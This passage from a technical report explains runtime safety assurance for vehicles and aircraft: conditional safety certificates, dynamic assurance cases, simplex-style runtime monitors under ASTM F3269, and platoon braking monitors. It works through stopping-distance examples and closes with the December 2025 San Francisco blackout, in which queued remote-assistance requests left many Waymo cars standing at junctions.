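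It also matters whether the machines are moving. The tractor and baler can stand still during the check, and the farmer can help, for example by confirming that a coupling is locked. Cars agreeing on which crosses a junction first can't stop to evaluate certificates. At 50 km/h, a car 100 metres from the junction arrives in about 7 seconds. If the check took 4 seconds, the car would cover more than half the distance before the check showed whether it could rely on the agreement. If a guarantee lapsed on the way, the cars would need a safe fallback, such as slowing down, and someone would have to verify that switching to it was safe too. Runtime monitors, the subject of the next section, can trigger such a fallback.

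### Safety cases that stay up to date

A digital dependability identity (DDI) would contain more than a ConSert, which contains the conclusions of a safety argument but not the argument itself. In *WAP*, Schneider and colleagues define a DDI as all the information that uniquely describes how dependable a component or system is. This includes how faults spread through it, what it requires of its partners, and the argument and evidence for its safety. The manufacturer creates the DDI during design, issues it with the product and maintains it for the product's life.

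DDIs would also help before a product goes into service. A supplier could send one to a carmaker in a common format, and software could combine it with those of other parts. This would save a lot of work because, according to *WAP*, an automotive company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of an engine and transmission controller each year. For systems that connect in the field, a central registry would let companies check new products against those already in use and learn of changes that affect their own products. ConSerts are a first step towards DDIs, but *WAP* describes them as limited to safety and not yet mature enough.

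A dynamic assurance case goes further by letting data from the running system support or undermine individual claims in the argument. (An assurance case is a safety case extended to other properties, such as security.) *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents one for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The vehicle's software is supposed to slow it down near obstacles, which requires reliable sensors. The case supports the claim that the sensors are reliable with an ordinary analysis of component failures and a runtime check. Every 50 milliseconds, software tests whether the reported distance, depth and speed of an obstacle fall within set ranges. If they do not, that part of the argument becomes invalid, and the vehicle can respond by entering a safe state. The evaluation software is not allowed to take control itself.

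This demonstration shows that software can link sensor data to a safety argument, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes the vehicle safer. The data came from a simulation, because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. The check would also miss many faults. It allows each horizontal distance to be anywhere from −50 to 50, so a sensor that reported an obstacle at 30 instead of 3 would pass. The default reading, in which every value is zero, also satisfies the published rule, so the rule alone would not reveal a sensor that had never sent any data.

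Wei and colleagues also compared the effort of three engineers who each built assurance cases for two subsystems.

| Method | Power supply | Navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written by hand | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| General modelling tools | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| The researchers' own tool | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

The differences are large, but only one person used each method, so some of the gap may be due to the engineers rather than the tools. The engineer who wrote documents by hand also did not produce a runtime case.

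Speed is another limitation. The researchers' tool took 0.1 seconds to fully evaluate a set of models with 109 elements and 4.1 seconds for the largest real set, which had 5,689. Even 0.1 seconds is twice the 50-millisecond interval, so a vehicle could recheck only a small part of its safety case that often, and engineers would have to choose which part.

### How a valid check could still permit something unsafe

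A certificate's claims can be false even if its digital signature is valid. The signature shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tractor still responds in 0.4 seconds after ten years of wear. Self-tests help only with the faults they can detect. The manufacturer could make the certificate expire or require an inspection to renew it, but either would bring back some of the manual work the method was meant to avoid.

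The shared vocabulary may also lack a hazard. Suppose an 8-tonne tractor has brakes that can exert a force of 32 kilonewtons, enough to slow it by 4 m/s². It pulls a 4-tonne baler that has no brakes. The same force now has to slow 12 tonnes, so the deceleration falls to about 2.7 m/s². From 5 m/s, the stopping distance increases from

5² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 metres to 5² ÷ (2 × 2.67) ≈ 4.7 metres.

If the industry's vocabulary covers the brakes' reliability and response time but not the weight they have to stop, the machines can satisfy every demand and still take 50% farther to stop. This is an interaction through the plant, which contracts about signals also leave out. Somebody has to discover the hazard, add a term for it to the standard and issue new ConSerts. Until then, older machines will keep accepting the combination.

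Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the combination. *WAP* assumes manufacturers agree that the application's supplier, here the baler's manufacturer, is responsible while it runs. Under the AEF scheme, manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products, and AEF only provides a framework for compatibility. Schneider and colleagues propose that responsibility for the whole should lie with whichever system coordinates the others while they cooperate. This could solve the earlier problem of the patient monitor and the paging system. If the monitor's manufacturer accepted responsibility for the whole warning, the monitor's ConSert could include the 10-second limit on the paging system as a demand. A slower paging system would fail the check, and staff would know not to rely on it. The arrangement is harder to apply to cars at a junction, where no manufacturer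 has an obvious reason to accept liability for everyone else's vehicles.

The software that evaluates the certificates is also critical to safety, because an error in it could permit the full mode when only the basic one is safe. ConSerts can be simple enough to test exhaustively. The baler's conditions, for example, have four yes-or-no inputs, so engineers can test all 16 combinations. Schneider and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering can make such an evaluator highly dependable. A tool that rechecks a large safety case or proves theorems in service would be much harder to certify. Rushby suggests that a program that assembles a system at runtime could also produce a proof for an independent checker to verify. The checker could be much simpler than that program, so experts would have less software to trust.

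### Use so far

Checking approvals at the moment of connection is already commercial practice in farming, through the AEF scheme. ConSerts have not reached that stage. In 2024, after more than ten years of work on them, Schneider and colleagues named no product on the market that relied on one. They considered the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle, but reported that safety engineers increasingly accept runtime assurance and that standardisation groups are discussing it. Fraunhofer IESE, the institute behind ConSerts, is also trying to reach working engineers with an open-source book. In the book's introduction, *Overture*, the institute writes that until now the method has been accessible mainly through scientific publications.

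## Can a monitor keep unverified behaviour within safe limits?

A ConSert determines which modes of operation machines may use, but it does not check what they do afterwards. A runtime monitor observes the system and intervenes when a stated safety condition is about to fail. If engineers can rely on the monitor, they may not have to verify the controller it watches. That controller could be a neural network, a flight controller that learns, or commercial software whose source code the manufacturer has never seen.

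### A complex controller and a simple backup

In the usual arrangement, called runtime assurance, a complex controller normally drives the system. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the system safe, though perhaps with worse performance. The monitor decides which controller should be in charge, and a switch passes on only that controller's commands. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, which used simplicity to control complexity.

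The monitor cannot simply check whether the system is safe now. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. The monitor has to apply a stricter switching condition:

The complex controller may stay in charge until the next check only if the backup could still keep the system safe, whatever state the system might have reached by then.

If the condition holds at one check, the backup can handle whatever state the system is in at the next. The monitor then checks the condition again, and either the complex controller continues or the backup takes over while it still can. Provided the system starts in a state the backup can handle, the monitor never detects danger too late for the backup to act.

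Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the monitor acts, and then slow the car by 5 m/s². To stop, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres,

so the monitor must act before the gap falls below 50 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At a gap of 51 metres the car could still stop, but by the next check the gap would be 49 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at any gap below 52 metres, or slightly earlier if the complex controller might be accelerating.

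Uncertainty moves the threshold further out. The figures below leave out the 2 metres between checks.

| What the monitor has to allow for | Gap at which it must act |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all its information is exact | 50 metres |
| The obstacle may be 3 metres closer than measured | 53 metres |
| The speed may be as high as 20.5 m/s | 52.3 metres |
| The road may be wet, allowing only 3 m/s² of braking | 76.7 metres |
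| All three | 83.3 metres |

Grip matters far more than the other two. If a monitor assumes the road is dry when it is wet and acts at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). Always assuming a wet road avoids this, but makes the monitor intervene almost 27 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

### The standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out this architecture for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. It adds an input manager, which checks that data is plausible before the monitor or the backup uses it. It also separates the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the braking example, the bound is a gap of zero and the threshold is a gap of 50 metres. If the system crosses the bound, the runtime assurance has failed, even if the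 monitor switched to the backup.

Developers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which some monitor can detect the danger and some backup can deal with it. They may not use the system outside those conditions. If the car's sensors have a range of 60 metres, driving at 20 m/s is covered on a dry road but not on a wet one, where the car would need 76.7 metres to stop. The developer could fit better sensors or limit the speed on wet roads to about 17.5 m/s.

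One benefit ASTM lists is that developers can revise the complex controller after certification with little change to the approval. This arrangement is attractive for adaptive systems and resembles Diemert and Weber's Type 0, in which a separate monitor keeps adaptation from affecting safety. But a revision can take the system outside the monitor's coverage. For example, if a new controller drives at 25 m/s, the car needs 75 metres to stop even on a dry road.

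According to Nagarajan and colleagues, one of whom works for the FAA, the monitor, switch and backup still need the same assurance level that the complex controller's function would otherwise require. They take less work to assure than the controller because they are simpler.

After developers derive requirements from F3269, write them into the aircraft's specification and verify them, an authority still has to accept the result. The authority may also change a standard before accepting it. In its 2026 list for small aeroplanes, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards*, the FAA accepts a guide on electrical loads only with every "should" replaced by "must". The same change to F3269 would require developers to limit false alarms and prevent frequent switching back and forth, which the standard now only recommends.

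The standard's main example of a system in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16s. The unverified "complex controller" is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. The system's use on the F-16 shows that a monitor can be practical when the hazard is well defined and the backup has one simple task, but not how often the system saves a pilot, intervenes needlessly or fails to help.

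### Monitoring every vehicle in a platoon

A follower in a platoon can keep a gap shorter than its full stopping distance because the vehicle ahead is also moving, but the gap must allow for that vehicle braking as hard as it can. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) describes a monitor that can wrap any platoon controller.

Every 0.1 seconds, the controller proposes an acceleration. The monitor simulates its own vehicle carrying out the proposal for 0.1 seconds and then braking fully until it stops. It also simulates the vehicle ahead immediately braking fully. Each measurement is an interval, and the monitor uses the least favourable values. The proposal is safe if the monitor's vehicle would stay behind the other throughout. This is the same switching condition as before, with full braking as the backup.

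The gap depends heavily on what the follower knows about its neighbour. Suppose a truck that can brake at 5 m/s² follows another vehicle, both at 20 m/s. Leaving out slopes, air resistance and measurement error, the truck travels 2 metres before it brakes and 40 while braking. If it knows nothing about the vehicle ahead, it assumes braking of 12 m/s², the worst case that Mair and Althoff use. That vehicle would stop in 16.7 metres, so the truck needs a gap of

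42 − 16.7 = 25.3 metres.

If the vehicle ahead is another truck that reports a limit of 6 m/s², it would need 33.3 metres to stop, and a gap of 8.7 metres is enough.

Vehicles in a platoon can drive even closer together by agreeing on a common limit on how hard they brake, which they have to revise when a vehicle joins or leaves. Before a vehicle can raise its limit, the one behind must confirm that it agrees, and may have to drop back first. A vehicle that accepts a lower limit must first check its distance to the vehicle in front. If a message gets lost, the vehicles keep the old limit. The protocol makes a vehicle get its neighbour's agreement before a change that would make the neighbour less safe. The companies behind the patient monitor and the paging system never had to get such agreement.

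When a proposal is unsafe, the software searches for the highest safe acceleration and brakes fully only as a last resort. In one simulation it often intervened, but it usually slowed the truck by less than 1 m/s². In another, five vehicles of different types kept safe distances when the leader braked fully, including after one of them had left the platoon. Each step took less than 80 of the 100 milliseconds available. All the tests were simulations, so they provide little evidence about real brakes and radios.

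The proof also cannot rule out every collision, because a car may cut in too closely for any controller to avoid one, even with full braking. The vehicle then brakes as hard as it can and warns the vehicles behind it where the collision is likely to happen. Mair and Althoff therefore guarantee only that their vehicles do not *cause* collisions. They keep interventions rare partly to preserve string stability, but the proof does not cover string stability.

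### Estimating the risk instead of assuming the worst

Monitors that assume the worst case intervene more often than necessary. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a published set of rules for safe distances between automated cars. Developers fix the parameters in advance, and human drivers break the resulting rules quite often, so a car that always obeys them may drive too cautiously. Under dynamic risk management, a running system estimates the current risk and its own capabilities, such as how well it can brake and sense its surroundings. The car would then adjust the parameters to the situation.

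In the braking example, a car that could detect wet roads would use a threshold of 76.7 metres on them and 50 metres on dry roads. But engineers would have to justify the car's estimate of road conditions as well as the formula. Suppose a tenth of all driving is on wet roads and the car mistakes a wet road for a dry one 1 per cent of the time. For one hour of driving in every thousand, its threshold would be almost 27 metres too short. A car that always used the wet-road threshold would avoid this error.

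A car that uses machine learning for perception can measure how uncertain that perception is and behave more cautiously when the uncertainty is high. But Schneider and colleagues report that the uncertainty is often so high that the car would react too frequently. Researchers are therefore trying to combine estimates from successive moments.

One proposal is to keep a simple, conventionally engineered safeguard as the last layer of defence, with more sophisticated layers outside it that ideally make it almost unnecessary. This protects against bad estimates but also limits the benefit of using estimates. If the last layer assumes a wet road, it will intervene at 76.7 metres even when the road is dry. If it assumes a dry road, it cannot compensate for an estimator that fails to detect rain. The benefit is easiest to justify when engineers can assure the estimate by ordinary means, as with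 a self-test of the brakes, and hardest when the estimate is a learned prediction of what a pedestrian will do.

### What a monitor can miss

According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture ensures that this does not affect safety. That holds only for the dangers the monitor was built to detect. The braking monitor checks only the road ahead, so it would brake just as hard with a truck close behind.

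In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose a broader monitor that checks whether the system is still within the bounds under which it was certified. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the monitor can detect a problem. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect. Even this broader monitor works only if someone has written down the bounds.

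There may also be no safe backup. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If it is so badly damaged that only an adaptive controller could fly it, runtime assurance has no safe controller to switch to.

Needless interventions are another drawback. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly detects danger once in a million checks. Each car would have one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 360 a day. Each could cause sudden braking in traffic. A monitor can also switch back and forth when the system stays near the threshold. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds, such as switching to the backup at 52 metres and returning control only at 60.

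Monitors can also conflict with each other. If one calls for a climb away from the ground and another calls for a descent away from traffic, ASTM requires an arbitrator that chooses between them, perhaps by picking the outcome with the lowest risk. ASTM allows separate runtime assurance systems on one aircraft as long as they do not compete to control the same output.

That condition does not rule out interactions through the plant. Suppose one monitor controls a car's brakes and another its steering. Their outputs are independent, but both rely on the same tyres, which can provide 5 m/s² of acceleration in total. If the steering monitor uses 3 m/s² of that to swerve, √(5² − 3²) = 4 m/s² is left for braking. The car then needs 60 metres to stop, but the braking monitor waited until 50 metres were left.

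### When a whole fleet is cautious at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If a car is unsure, it may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. As in the architecture described above, the car does something cautious when in doubt, although here the backup depends on a person.

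*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also produced a spike in requests for confirmation. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

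The filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but only 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) therefore overstate the number of cars when they refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

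Even so, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

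A simple model shows how a precaution that works for one car can fail for hundreds. The figures are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 30 assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the assistants can handle 3,600 an hour. If each car asks for help once an hour, there are about 800 requests and hardly any waiting. Now suppose an outage makes each car ask after every 6 minutes of driving. The cars would make 8,000 requests an hour if they never had to wait, but the assistants can answer only 3,600. Each car therefore gets one answer every

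800 ÷ 3,600 hours ≈ 13.3 minutes,

of which it spends 6 minutes driving and 7.3 waiting. At any moment about 440 of the 800 cars are standing still. Testing a single car at a dark junction would have shown a wait of 30 seconds.

This was largely an interaction failure, because the cars that waited for confirmation were doing what their designers intended. Fortune (2025) reports that the safety researcher Philip Koopman saw it as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The confirmation requests also rested on an outdated assumption. Waymo had introduced them during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale. By March 2026, according to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

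Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its director of product management as saying that cars in a marked region do not need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. This should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but it also removes a human check in the conditions where cars most often requested one and makes the whole fleet depend on one piece of information.

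Gridlock involving Waymo cars returned on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor asked the state to require proof that such systems can handle large-scale incidents. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed. In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), a problem that an update for dark traffic lights could not have helped with.
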